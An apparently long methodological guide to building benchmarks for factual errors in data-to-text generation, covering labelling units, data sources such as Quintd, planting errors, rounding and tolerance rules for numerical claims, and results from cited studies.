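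Some sentences are misleading only because of the sentence before them. After a sentence about the Memphis Grizzlies' leading scorer, a generated story continued, "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas did score 15, but for the Suns. Thomson and Reiter call this a context error and count 19 among the 418 errors they found. Under the decision list above, the sentence is misleading rather than hallucinated, because what it states is true.

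A sentence is harder to label alone when the previous sentence supplies its subject. In "South lost passengers over the summer. Traffic peaked at 151,000 in July," the second sentence makes a false claim about South. An annotator who sees only that sentence may match it to North's July figure and mark it correct. Annotators therefore need to see the whole text even if they label one sentence at a time.

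| Case | Number of errors by span | Effect on sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong name or two wrong numbers | 1 or 2 | None |
| "30-20" with both numbers wrong | 2, though some annotators mark 1 | None |
| Pronoun that repeats an error in the same sentence | 1 or 2 | None |
| Pronoun that repeats an error from the previous sentence | 1 or 2 | One or two hallucinated sentences |
| Sentence that is false only after the previous one | 0 or 1 | Faithful or hallucinated, depending on what the annotator sees |

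### Long sentences

A sentence with more claims has more chances to be wrong. If each claim is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, a sentence with $k$ claims is hallucinated with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, a sentence with one claim has a 3% chance of containing an error, and a sentence with four has an 11.5% chance. A generator that puts several claims in each sentence will therefore have a higher sentence-level error rate than one that writes short sentences, even if both make the same number of mistakes. Its rate can be higher even if it makes fewer mistakes. With four claims per sentence and 2% of claims wrong, 7.8% of its sentences contain an error, compared with 3% for a generator that writes one claim per sentence and gets 3% of them wrong.

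In practice the effect is smaller, because errors cluster. A single wrong name makes both claims about Lou Williams false. In the ChatGPT biographies, 58% of claims were supported. If errors were independent and every sentence had 4.4 claims, about 89% of sentences would mix supported and unsupported claims, but Min and colleagues found that only 40% did. Part of the gap comes from varying sentence lengths, and part from biographies of little-known people, which had far more errors than the rest. With clustered errors, the hallucination rate for four-claim sentences lies between 3% and 11.5%. Builders should report the average number of claims per sentence, or at least the average number of words, next to each generator's hallucination rate.

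### Choosing a unit

If the budget allows, it is best to mark error spans and report results by sentence. The formula then gives the sentence labels, and developers can still see which words are wrong. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) takes a similar approach. Three researchers mark every error span and its category, and the counts can then be added up by text, system or subject area.

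Annotating spans takes time. *Generation Challenges* (2021) reports that annotators using Thomson and Reiter's method each needed 20 to 30 minutes for a 300-word story. With three annotators, each story cost about $30 and also took half an hour of a researcher's time. Kasner and colleagues used texts averaging 118 words. They paid about 50 cents per text, and their annotators spent about two minutes on each. However, the quality was lower, and when the researchers checked 108 of these annotations, they judged 49 fully correct. They still argue that the detail in the annotations justifies accepting the noise.

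Much of this time goes into checking figures, which a sentence label requires too. Sentence labels save time mainly by letting an annotator stop at the first error in a sentence. That would save a lot in Thomson and Reiter's stories, which had about 20 errors each, but little in texts by a good generator, because an annotator has to check every claim in a faithful sentence.

A plain sentence label is enough when the builder only wants to know how often each generator hallucinates, or when the detectors under test flag whole sentences. It works best if most sentences contain one or two claims. Annotators should still add a short note on what is wrong so someone else can check the label.

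Labelling every claim is worth the cost mainly when the number of claims per sentence varies between generators. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography, even though a language model had done the initial split into claims. Dentan and colleagues' annotators labelled about 350 claims an hour, but the claims were very short. A builder who can't afford to label every claim in the benchmark can split a random sample of each generator's sentences into claims to estimate the number of claims per sentence.

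## Choosing the data and the texts to be labelled

A benchmark can only measure errors that its tables allow a generator to make. The passenger table has two series, so a generator can wrongly claim that North carried nearly twice as many passengers as South. A table with one series would not test for that error. A builder who wants to test comparisons and trends therefore has to choose tables that support such claims before collecting any text.

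### Size, length and gaps

The number of possible claims grows much faster than the table. With $s$ series of $n$ values each, a writer can compare any two values in one series, or any two series at the same date. The number of such comparisons is

$$s\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + n\,\frac{s(s-1)}{2}$$

The passenger table allows 64 comparisons between two cells in the same row or column. A table of six stations over two years has nine times as many cells but allows 2,016 such comparisons. Large tables are a harder test for generators, but they are also harder for annotators, who have to find the right cells for every claim.

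The length of a series limits which claims it can support. Eight monthly values are enough for claims about growth and peaks, but not for the claim that summers are always busier, which needs at least two years of data.

Missing values change which claims follow from the table. If North's May cell were blank, even "North peaked in July" would strictly be unsupported, because the May figure might have been higher. "July had the highest recorded figure" would still be faithful. A builder can blank out cells in complete tables to control how often values are missing, but the benchmark should also include tables with real gaps if it is meant to represent data that has them.

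### Quintd

Quintd is a tool that downloads records from five sources so that researchers can test generators on them. Kasner and Dušek introduced it in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (2024). They chose public sources that came in common formats and suited a familiar writing task. Their data set, Quintd-1, has 100 development records and 100 test records for each task. The input lengths below come from *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, which used the same test records. The lengths are in tokens, the pieces of words and numbers that a language model reads.

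| Task | Source | Average input (tokens) | GPT-3.5 texts with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day weather forecast | OpenWeather | 3,294 | 75% |
| Phone description | GSMArena | 1,280 | 57% |
| Ice hockey game summary | RapidAPI | 335 | 76% |
| Caption for a health time series | Our World in Data | 3,742 | 57% |
| Description of a person, company, film or country | Wikidata | 122 | 38% |

Each source needed its own sampling method. For phones, Kasner and Dušek took ten products from every available brand and drew 100 of these at random, so that the big brands would not dominate. For weather, they chose towns at random but downloaded all the forecasts on 3 January 2024, so the sample has little northern-hemisphere summer weather. The health series have only one column each, which suits trend claims but rules out comparisons between series.

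Kasner and Dušek found several problems using the development records. Generators mentioned identifiers and timestamps, so the researchers removed irrelevant fields by hand. They also added units, because the generators guessed one when a record gave a wind speed without it. They thinned some weather and health inputs, which ran to more than 10,000 tokens, to fit the models. Annotators have to check texts against the thinned version, because leaving out a peak that was missing from the input is not a generator error.

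Kasner and Dušek then had three small open models and GPT-3.5 write a text for each of the 500 test records. Human annotators found at least one error in 86% of the texts by Llama 2, 81% by Mistral, 76% by Zephyr and 61% by GPT-3.5. When GPT-4 annotated the same texts, the figures were between 76% and 94%. These figures include misleading and badly written passages and count whole texts instead of sentences, so they are not hallucination rates in the strict sense. For GPT-3.5, the human annotators found contradicted claims in 38% of texts and unsupported claims in 29%.

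### Difficulty levels

GPT-3.5's overall figure of 61% is the average of the last column in the table, so it depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. Without the Wikidata task it would be 66%. A builder can avoid being tied to one mix by reporting the rate $h_l$ for each level or domain $l$. Anyone can then combine the rates with weights $w_l$ that match their own use:

$$h = \sum_l w_l h_l, \qquad \sum_l w_l = 1$$

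If 70% of a publisher's texts are weather forecasts and 30% describe people and companies, GPT-3.5's expected figure is 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 38%, or about 64%.

The breakdown also shows where one generator is better than another. GPT-3.5 beat Zephyr by 15 points overall and by 28 points on both health captions and Wikidata descriptions, but the two tied at 76% on ice hockey.

Difficulty levels should depend only on properties of the table, such as its number of cells, series, turning points and blanks. If a builder calls a table hard because generators failed on it, the hard level will have a high error rate by construction. Input length alone is a poor guide to difficulty. GPT-3.5 made errors in more of the hockey summaries than the health summaries, although the hockey records are less than a tenth as long as the health series.

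A benchmark builder can isolate the effect of length by making several versions of one table with different numbers of rows. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* does this with health series for training, keeping 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the rows in their original order. The same method would give a test set tables of ten different lengths on the same subject.

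Each level needs enough texts to keep the margin of error small. With 100 texts, a share near 57% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way, so GPT-3.5's four-point lead over Zephyr on phones could easily be due to chance. Splitting those 100 texts evenly into three levels, the number ChartInsighter uses, would widen the margin to about 17 points within each level.

### Contamination and fresh records

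Contamination means that a model's training data included the benchmark. A contaminated generator may reproduce a memorized reference text, and a contaminated detector may have been trained on the labels. Either would get a score that it could not repeat on new data. Kasner and Dušek assume that any published test set may end up in training data, so they built Quintd, a tool for downloading new records, instead of only publishing a data set. Kasner and colleagues later used Quintd to collect new weather and phone records, and added football matches.

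Newly downloaded data can still contain old facts. One of the phones in Quintd-1 went on sale in 2014, and one of the health series gives life expectancy in Djibouti since 1950. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* suggests that language models have already learned much of the phone data. This knowledge can help a generator, but it can also lead to claims that the input data doesn't support. Llama 2 added a founding year and a headquarters when describing the company Driven Brands, and GPT-4 marked both as impossible to check against the record.

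Weather forecasts and last night's games are new to any model, but the data may not be available later. OpenWeather's free service supplied only the forecasts current at the time of the request, so nobody can download the forecasts of 3 January 2024 again. Benchmark builders have to store the records with their download date. Once published, the records can leak into training data like any other test set, so it is sensible to hold some back or download new ones for each new round of models.

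Under the source-data standard, a builder can also alter old records. Suppose a phone has a 13-megapixel camera and the builder changes the record to 8. A generator that still writes 13 is using its memory, and the sentence is hallucinated. This method doesn't work under the world standard, because the altered record is false.

### Prompts, length and generators

The prompt affects which errors appear. When Kasner and Dušek added an example record to the prompt, the generators used names from the example in texts about other records. Asking for accuracy did not prevent errors. A request for a general summary may produce mostly copied figures, so a builder who wants trend claims should ask for them, for instance by requesting a description of how traffic changed over time.

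Longer texts and sentences have more room for errors. According to the human annotators, Mistral made 3.85 errors per text and Llama 2 made 3.18. But Mistral's texts averaged 115 tokens and Llama 2's only 84, so Mistral made fewer errors per 100 tokens (3.4 against 3.8). Asking every model for the same length in the prompt makes the comparison fairer. Kasner and colleagues asked for about five sentences. Kasner and Dušek set a maximum of 512 tokens, well above the average length of the texts. A low maximum would cut some texts off mid-sentence.

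Software faults can look like hallucinations. Kasner and Dušek found that some of their inputs had been cut short without warning and that some prompts used the wrong template for the model. If a generator receives only half a table, its output may contain made-up values for the other half. Benchmark builders should therefore save the exact input with each generated text.

It is best to give several generators the same records, so that differences between their outputs don't come from the data. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of errors in mathematical models written by AI, gave 13 generators the same 484 problems, producing 6,292 outputs for experts to review.

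Even texts from a varied set of generators become outdated. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* tested GPT-4.1 on the Quintd-1 records, with GPT-5.1 as annotator, and found an average of 0.57 errors per text. With GPT-4 as annotator, GPT-3.5 had averaged 2.42. The size of the drop is uncertain because the annotators differ, but the pattern of errors also changed. GPT-3.5 made the most errors on weather, with 5.02 per text, while GPT-4.1 made only 0.76 there and did worst on phones, with 1.05. GPT-4.1 is no longer a current model either. Good results on texts from 2024 therefore mostly show that a detector can find errors that generators now make less often.

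### Natural and planted errors

As generators improve, natural errors take more annotation time to collect. If 5% of sentences are hallucinated, a builder who wants 200 hallucinated sentences needs about 4,000 sentences, or 800 five-sentence texts. Kasner and colleagues' annotators took 129 seconds per text. At that pace, one person would need about 29 hours to check all 800 texts, and three people who each checked every text would need 86 hours in total.

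The alternative is to plant errors in correct texts. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* gives the usual reasons: natural errors are rare and unpredictable, vary between models, and are costly to annotate. With planted errors, the builder knows exactly which words are wrong and can produce as many examples of each type as needed. New planted errors can also replace old ones that may have leaked into training data.

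Belikova and Rykov describe a middle way: the builder makes errors more likely but leaves the model to produce them. One data set they discuss left out the information needed to answer its questions. In the passenger example, a builder could delete South's row and still ask for a comparison of the two stations. However, the resulting data set will contain far more invented figures than ordinary use would produce.

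### Planting an error

The procedure has six steps.

1. **Take a sentence that annotators have confirmed as faithful.** If it already contains an error, the planted one will not be the only one.
2. **Choose what to change.** The main options are a value, a direction, a period or an entity. To create an unsupported claim, add a fact instead of changing one.
3. **Make a plausible replacement.** Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, replaced numbers with others of the same length and moved years by no more than five. They changed every occurrence of a word, so that the text would not contradict itself.
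4. **Verify that the new sentence is false.** "North's traffic rose in June" remains true if "June" becomes "July". A change from 24% to 25% may fall within the tolerance rule.
5. **Check the fluency.** A detector could flag "fell to a new high" without looking at the table.
6. **Record the original, the change and the error span.**

Step 4 matters even after automatic filtering. For names and opposites, Iwamoto and colleagues used a language model to filter out replacements that meant the same as the original, which removed about a fifth of the replacements. Among the 1,100 planted cases in their test set, they still found 30 with no error and 75 where a reader could spot the error from the grammar or the odd replacement alone.

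Language models can also insert errors, but they sometimes change more than one fact when asked to change only one. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, asked GPT-4o to alter one fact per sentence in texts about travel. It turned a cozy one-bedroom vacation home "steps to" One World Trade Center into a spacious three-bedroom apartment "miles away", which changes at least three facts. They also had it create unsupported claims by keeping the original sentence and adding to it. In one example, it kept a correct booking price and added that this was roughly the cost of a new iPhone 14.

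Here are four errors planted in correct sentences about the passenger table. The last column is a judgement about strong current models. A builder could test it by running several of them on similar tables.

| Change | Correct sentence | Planted error | Would a real model make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | North's traffic rose 24% from January to August. | 24% → 29% | Possibly. The increase was 29,000, so this confuses a difference with a percentage. |
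| Direction | South's traffic fell from June to July. | fell → rose | Unlikely. The two figures are next to each other. |
| Period | North's largest monthly rise came in May. | May → June | Quite possibly. Finding the answer takes seven subtractions, and June had the second-largest rise. |
| Entity | South peaked at 101,000 in March. | South → North | Unlikely with two stations, more likely with twenty. |

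Weaker models do make the unlikely kinds of error. In Quintd-1, Llama 2 wrote that a hockey team had won a game that it lost 1–5. But in this example, a good model may be most likely to call North's growth "steady" or give a reason for South's decline. A benchmark made only of swaps would miss both errors.

### Nine types of financial error

The most detailed recent test of planting hallucinations comes from finance. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) took 454 questions from PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about US company filings, and had a generator attempt nine types of hallucinated answer to each, making 4,086 examples. They checked in a separate pass whether each answer was hallucinated, then ran a detector based on a language model.

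| Type of error attempted | Confirmed as hallucinated | Confirmed errors the detector missed |
|---|---|---|
| In the style of PHANTOM's own examples | 66.3% | 46.8% |
| Reasoning error | 88.1% | 38.2% |
| Instruction drift | 87.2% | 28.5% |
| Unsupported inference | 100% | 26.4% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 99.8% | 23.6% |
| Entity | 78.8% | 17.6% |
| Date or period | 97.1% | 11.1% |
| Number | 88.1% | 6.8% |
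| Regulation | 99.6% | 5.3% |

Verification confirmed 3,654 of the attempts. Without it, more than a tenth of the examples would have been mislabelled. The failures were uneven, with one in five attempts to plant a wrong entity producing no hallucination.

The detector correctly judged whether an answer was hallucinated in 80.2% of cases, but 89% of the examples were hallucinated, so a program that flagged everything would have scored higher. Chen and colleagues raised the figure to 95.6% with a prompt that instructed the detector to decide first whether the answer was hallucinated and then which type of hallucination it was. This version also had access to the correct answer, which a detector in ordinary use would not have. Anyone who builds a benchmark by planting errors should include many faithful sentences and choose their share deliberately, because F1, like accuracy, depends on how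 common errors are.

Chen and colleagues' most surprising finding is that larger departures from the correct answer were harder to detect. The detector tended to catch answers in which a few words had changed and to miss those that were mostly rewritten. The length of the source document made no difference. The relation between the size of the change and detection was statistically significant for five of the nine error types. Numbers and dates showed the same trend, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Entities and PHANTOM-style errors showed no clear relation.

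"Departure" here means how much the wording changes, not how large the numerical error is. Changing 149,000 to 148,000 or to 900,000 replaces one figure in each case, so the study does not show that large numerical errors are harder to find. It suggests that a benchmark made only of one-word swaps will be too easy for detectors, and that some of the planted errors should be whole rewritten sentences.

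Planted errors can also be detectable from superficial features such as length. In PHANTOM's original data, hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0, so a detector could do well by flagging long answers without using the filings. Before releasing a benchmark, a builder should check whether length, or any other feature unrelated to the data, predicts the label.

### How closely planted errors resemble natural ones

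How closely planted errors resemble real ones depends on the task. The resemblance was close in multiplication, where the kinds of mistake are limited. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 real calculation errors by a language model and generated 10,000 planted candidates for each, and nearly all of the real errors appeared among the candidates. Wrong percentages in generated texts may be similar, since most come from a few slips, such as dividing by the wrong month's figure.

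In open-ended text, however, planted errors may not resemble real ones. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) cites Guerreiro and colleagues' argument that planted errors are fundamentally unlike real hallucinations in machine translation, some of which are unrelated to the source sentence. *HAD* (2025), which trained detectors mostly on planted errors, notes that its detectors look for one error span at a time, while real texts often contain several that may overlap.

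Iwamoto and colleagues compared how well models detect planted and real errors in newspaper articles. GPT-5.4 had a word-level F1 of 52.0% on the planted errors but only 16.9% on 147 errors that the newspaper had corrected. The model had no source data in either test and had to rely on context and general knowledge, so the gap may well be smaller when a detector can consult a table.

They also compared the newspaper's errors with those of language models. Wrong orders of magnitude and wrong units accounted for 26 of 234 corrections, but for at most one of 620 errors in two collections of model answers. The comparison is rough because many of those answers came from a data set whose creators had induced the errors on purpose. Still, changing 149,000 to 14,900 probably produces an error more typical of a reporter than of a language model.

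The best evidence for planting errors comes from *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews. Detectors trained on errors planted by one language model did almost as well on errors planted by two others. On 1,161 real reviews, the best detector trained on planted errors found all 20 genuine errors. But it also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without errors, about 250 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags were correct.

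A set of planted errors is useful for training detectors and finding which types of error they miss, but claims about performance in real use must be based on natural errors. *OptArgus* keeps correct, planted and natural examples in separate parts. A builder with a small budget can do the same by labelling a few hundred sentences from current generators, planting errors in roughly the proportions found in those sentences, and reporting scores for each part separately.

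## Judging numbers and comparisons

To check a numerical claim, an annotator finds the right cells, does any arithmetic needed, and decides whether the stated figure is close enough to the result. The last step needs a written tolerance rule, because annotators who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about whether a text may round 149,000 passengers to 150,000.

### Copied values and the rounding rule

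Copied values are the easiest case. For "North carried 149,000 passengers in August," the annotator finds the cell and compares the station, month, figure and unit. A claim with the right digits can still have the wrong scale. The passenger table is in thousands, so "149 passengers" is too low by a factor of 1,000. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) hid figures in sentences from US company reports and had language models restore them from the tables. Llama 3.3 70B restored 37.0% correctly. Without errors of scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million", it would have reached 57.7%.

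Writing the same value in a different way is not an error. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a proposal for verifying figures in generated answers, includes a list of equivalent forms, so 149K and 149 thousand both match 149,000.

For rounded figures, let $x$ be the value from the data, $y$ the stated value, and $10^k$ the place of the last digit in $y$ that counts. The stated value passes if

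$$|y - x| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^k$$

North's traffic grew by 24.17%. "24%" has no decimals, so $k = 0$ and the limit is 0.5. It passes because it is off by 0.17, while "25%" fails. With one decimal, the limit is 0.05, so "24.2%" passes, but "24.1%" fails because it is off by 0.07. The rounding rule in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* instead rounds both values to a preset number of decimals. With zero decimals, "24.4%" would pass, although its first decimal is wrong.

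Trailing zeros are harder to judge. If the four zeros in "150,000" come from rounding, the figure passes for any month with a value between 145,000 and 155,000. If the text is supposed to be accurate to the thousand, the figure fails for August. Published rules differ. Zhang and colleagues take the last non-zero digit as a figure's precision and round both figures to the coarser precision, so 100 matches 110. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, gives the same pair as an example of an error. Its instructions allow rounding only between figures with different numbers of digits, such as 100.1 and 100.

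Experiments with readers give some support to the stricter rule. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, asked 420 English speakers whether a sentence such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl" was a reasonable description when there were 33. People accepted a small gap more often for round numbers than for numbers like 32. But when other participants had to say what such sentences meant, they overwhelmingly took round numbers as exact. The experiments used small counts of objects, and some linguists hold that people normally hear round numbers as approximate. Still, given these two results, annotators will probably accept more figures if the form asks whether a number is "reasonable" than if it asks whether it is correct.

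A workable rule for the passenger table is to treat zeros as significant down to the thousands place. Under this rule, "150,000" is an error for August unless the text adds a word like "about". The annotator labels the error "rounding only", and anyone who prefers the lenient rule can exclude errors with that label.

A flat percentage margin is easier to program but too loose for copied values. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026), which checks statistical reports, accepts numbers within 5% of a value in the data. Around North's August figure, that margin runs from 141,550 to 156,450, which also includes the June and July figures. The choice of margin can also change a score greatly. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, gave 50 financial calculations to a small language model trained on such tasks. The model got 6% exactly right and 32% right to within 1%.

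### From two cells to the whole table

| Claim | Check | Likely mistake | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied value: "North carried 149,000 in August." | Read the cell | Wrong month, station or unit | Rounding rule |
| Derived value: "North grew 24% from January to August." | (149 − 120) / 120 = 24.2% | Dividing by the August figure, which gives 19.5% | Rounding rule |
| Comparison: "North carried 56,000 more than South in August." | 149 − 93 = 56 | Reversing the stations or mixing months | None for the direction; rounding rule for the gap |
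| Superlative: "North's largest monthly rise came in May." | Calculate all seven changes; May's 12,000 is the largest | Checking only the month named | None |
| Ratio: "North carried 1.6 times as many as South in August." | 149 / 93 = 1.602 | Writing "160% more" instead of "60% more" | Rounding rule |
| Average: "North averaged 136,500 a month." | 1,092 / 8 = 136.5 | Leaving out a month | Rounding rule |

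People often use such calculations when they describe a table. Moosavi, Rücklé and colleagues, in *SciGen* (2021), looked at 30 randomly chosen tables from scientific articles and found that the text used arithmetic to describe 60% of them. They also give an example of a mistaken comparison. A new feature had improved two systems on all four test sets, most of all on one called Glockner. The incorrect description placed the largest change on the right test set but said that the feature had made both systems worse.

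Vague comparisons such as "far more" and "by a large margin" have no obvious threshold. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) instructs its checking model to judge such phrases relative to the scale of the results. This rule is sensible, but two annotators can still apply it differently. Benchmark builders can instead set a numerical threshold for each data set, such as requiring a difference of at least 20% for "far more".

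**Superlatives.** A superlative is a claim about every cell in its range, so the annotator has to check them all. If two months tie for first place, "joint highest" is supported but "the highest" is not. The table must also cover the whole range claimed. July was North's busiest month from January to August, but "the busiest month of the year" is unsupported because the table stops in August. Peaks and lows can also be part of a trend claim, which needs further rules.

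**Ratios.** Some people read "1.6 times more" as 1.6 times as many, and others as 2.6 times as many. The guidelines should specify one reading. The first is safer because writers often use the phrase that way.

**Totals and averages.** Percentages for parts of a table usually cannot be averaged. North grew 24.2% and South shrank 5.1%, for a mean of 9.5%. The stations' combined traffic grew by more, 11.0% (from 218,000 to 242,000), because North is larger. Adding the parts gives the full total only if the table lists every part. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) had language models look for errors in simplified company accounts. GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because the accounts gave current assets of $35.0 billion. The addition was right, but the simplified accounts had left out other assets. Similarly, 242,000 is the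 August total for two stations, and the table does not show whether the network has more.

### Percentages, percentage points and the base

North's share of all passengers was 120/218, or 55.0%, in January and 149/242, or 61.6%, in August. Calculated before rounding, the share rose by 6.5 percentage points, or 11.9% relative to January. "North's share rose 6.5%" is therefore an error, even though 6.5 is the correct number of percentage points.

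These figures also show why annotators should round only once, at the end. Subtracting the rounded shares gives 6.6 points, but the unrounded difference is 6.52, which rounds to 6.5. Dividing 6.5 by 55.0 gives 11.8%, but the unrounded result is 11.85%, which rounds to 11.9%. Both "6.6 points" and "11.8%" narrowly fail the rounding rule and are good examples of errors to mark "rounding only".

Every percentage also has a base, the number the calculation divides by. In August, North carried 60% more passengers than South (56/93), and South carried 38% fewer than North (56/149). A generated sentence such as "South carried 60% fewer passengers than North" uses the right difference but the wrong base. Annotators can avoid repeating the mistake by writing down the base before they calculate.

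### Data that are already rounded

If two values are each rounded to the nearest unit $u$, each may be off by up to $u/2$, so their difference may be off by up to $u$. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tested claims in research papers, found this problem in seven claims. One was a gain of 21.8 points, calculated as 79.1 minus 57.3. Since each score was rounded to one decimal, the gain could be anywhere from 21.7 to 21.9, and checking whether 21.8 was correct would require the unrounded results.

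The effect on percentages is larger. If the passenger table is rounded to thousands, North's January figure could be anything from 119,500 to 120,500 and its August figure anything from 148,500 to 149,500. Growth could therefore be anywhere between 23.2% and 25.1%, so the operator's records might show 23%, 24% or 25%. The simplest solution under the source-data standard is to treat the printed figures as exact, because they are all the generator saw. If the generator worked from unrounded records and the annotators have only the rounded table, the rule has to allow for the missing digits. Panda told the models to ignore differences of up to one unit of the accounts' precision.

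Equal figures in a rounded table don't necessarily mean the underlying numbers are equal. If the table showed 96 for both stations in some month, it would support "the same number to the nearest thousand" but not "exactly the same number."

Rounding errors grow over several steps. In Zhang and colleagues' data, one sentence reports that a property fund paid $20.2 million for 90% of a venture, which bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. The models had to work out the $20.2 million. A table showed that an 18.1% share of the centre's mortgage was $7.2 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro used this share to calculate the whole mortgage, subtracted it from the price and took 90% of the rest, which gives about $20.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the mortgage and answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of the full price.

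Gemini gave the correct answer of $20.2 million, but it made a division error, putting the mortgage at $39.7 million instead of $39.8 million. With the right mortgage figure, the answer is $20.1 million, which would fail a strict comparison with the report. The rounded inputs allow any answer from about $19.7 million to $20.5 million. For calculations with several steps, a benchmark builder should work out this range and accept any figure inside it.

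### "About", "nearly" and "more than"

Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues (2015), in *Natural language of uncertainty*, asked online workers for the smallest and largest values that phrases such as "roughly 25%" could mean, and collected 6,038 ranges. For numbers with no qualifying word, 94% of the answers were a single value. "About", "around", "approximately" and "roughly" all produced wider ranges, which were similar across the four words.

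The ranges were often narrower than the researchers expected. "2,300" could be the result of rounding anything from 2,250 to 2,350, a range of 100. Adding "about" should widen that range, but 48% of the ranges for "about" were narrower than the one implied by rounding alone. Ferson and colleagues also outline fixed meanings for these words, in which "around" allows a range five times as wide as "about". Their own readers didn't distinguish the two words this way, so an annotation guideline shouldn't either.

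Other words divided readers:

- **"Over" and "above".** In 42% of answers, the smallest possible value was higher than the number itself. The rest mostly included the number.
- **"Nearly".** Some people gave ranges on both sides of the number, and others only below it.
- **"At least" and "no less than".** Almost everyone included the number.

A fixed margin does not work for "about". *Less is More* (2020), which answered questions from a database, treated "approximately 14" as 9 to 19 and used the same margin of 5 for every number above 5. Some correct answers fell outside the range. A margin of 5 is 36% of 14 but only 3% of 149. A percentage margin scales better, and the table below uses 5% of the stated number. That is wider than many readers' ranges, so a stricter benchmark could use 2% or 3%.

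| Wording | The true value must be | Example from the passenger table |
|---|---|---|
| About, around, roughly, approximately | Within 5% of the stated number | North's growth of 24.17%: "about 25%" passes, "about 20%" fails |
| Nearly, almost | Below the stated number by no more than 5% | "Nearly 150,000" passes for August (149,000) but not for July (151,000) |
| More than, over, above | Higher than the stated number | "Over 150,000" passes for July |
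| At least | Equal to or higher than the stated number | "At least 149,000" passes for August |
| Nearly twice, almost twice | From 1.9 to just under 2 times | North against South in August, 1.60, fails |

The table sets no upper limit for "more than", so "North carried more than 100,000 passengers in August" passes even though the real figure was nearly 150,000. If the sentence gives a false impression in context, the annotator can label it misleading.

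A builder who plants a wrong number after "about" should choose one well outside the margin. *NumPert* (2025), which tests programs that check claims, makes its false versions by multiplying the original number by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5 and rounding. The results would be wrong under almost any tolerance rule, so the labels are safe. But errors this large are easy to detect, so a benchmark should also include some smaller ones.

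### More calculation, more errors

The models that Zhang and colleagues tested made more errors on figures that took more calculation. Financial experts sorted 300 of the hidden figures into four levels. The table shows the percentage that each model restored correctly.

| Model | One cell (212 figures) | One measure, several periods or categories (58) | Two measures (22) | Three or more measures or several steps (8) |
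|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2 | 93.1 | 81.8 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0 | 36.2 | 31.8 | 0.0 |

With only eight figures at the hardest level, one more correct answer would add 12.5 points. A larger set of 2,406 figures from 453 companies shows a less regular pattern. Gemini scored 91.8% on single cells and 96.3% on two measures, and Llama also did better on two measures. In that set, each figure's difficulty level came from a vote among the models that had answered correctly, so it is less reliable than the experts' sorting. The set also leaves out any figure that one of three language models had labelled impossible to work out, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

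Claude Sonnet 4's reported overall score on the larger set is 95.6%, and it got 97.0% of the lookups and eight of the ten hardest figures right. The scores near zero belong to weaker models. Panda therefore misreads these results when it summarises them as a collapse of top models from 95.6% on simple lookups to near 0% on multivariate calculations. At least one of the numbers in Claude's row must also be a misprint, because weighting its four printed scores by the number of figures gives an overall score of 92% or 93%.

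Panda tested newer models on the related task of deciding whether a company's accounts contained an inconsistency. The test had 43 sets of accounts without errors and 62 with one planted error each. Seven of the 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged all 105 sets, so their perfect recall is no evidence of good arithmetic. GPT-4.1 flagged 41 of the 43 correct sets. In 39 of those, its calculation was right but it had treated missing items as mistakes, as with Cisco. The prompt probably contributed, because it listed simplified accounting relationships to check.

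The older Claude Sonnet 4 judged all 105 sets correctly, partly because some planted errors had left figures like $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded the planted figures, Claude found 79% of the errors and still raised no false alarms. Builders who plant numerical errors should therefore give them the same precision as the surrounding figures.

### Three levels of detectability

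Some numerical claims are hard to check because they contain no number. Li and Liu sorted unsupported claims in financial summaries into three levels by how a program could find them:

1. **Overt:** an amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion".
2. **Covert-explicit:** an amount without one, such as "3.3 billion".
3. **Covert-implicit:** a claim about quantities without an amount, such as "revenue increased" or "maintained stable debt levels". Unsupported percentages also go here.

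One study used three versions of Mistral 7B, a small model, to summarise 240 texts, 160 synthetic and 80 from real company reports. Half of each group contained no absolute figures. A program then compared each summary with its source.

| Version of the model | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| With extra training on financial language | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
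| With further training on financial questions and arithmetic | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The abstract gives 98%, but the detailed counts match 90.8%. In one source text, data-centre revenue had risen 142%. The original model repeated this correctly. The other two versions gave growth of 11% to 14% and added a revenue figure of USD 1.3 billion that was not in the source. Half of the third version's summaries contained the same invented amount, "USD 1011 million". The results come from one small model family, so they do not show how often current large models invent figures.

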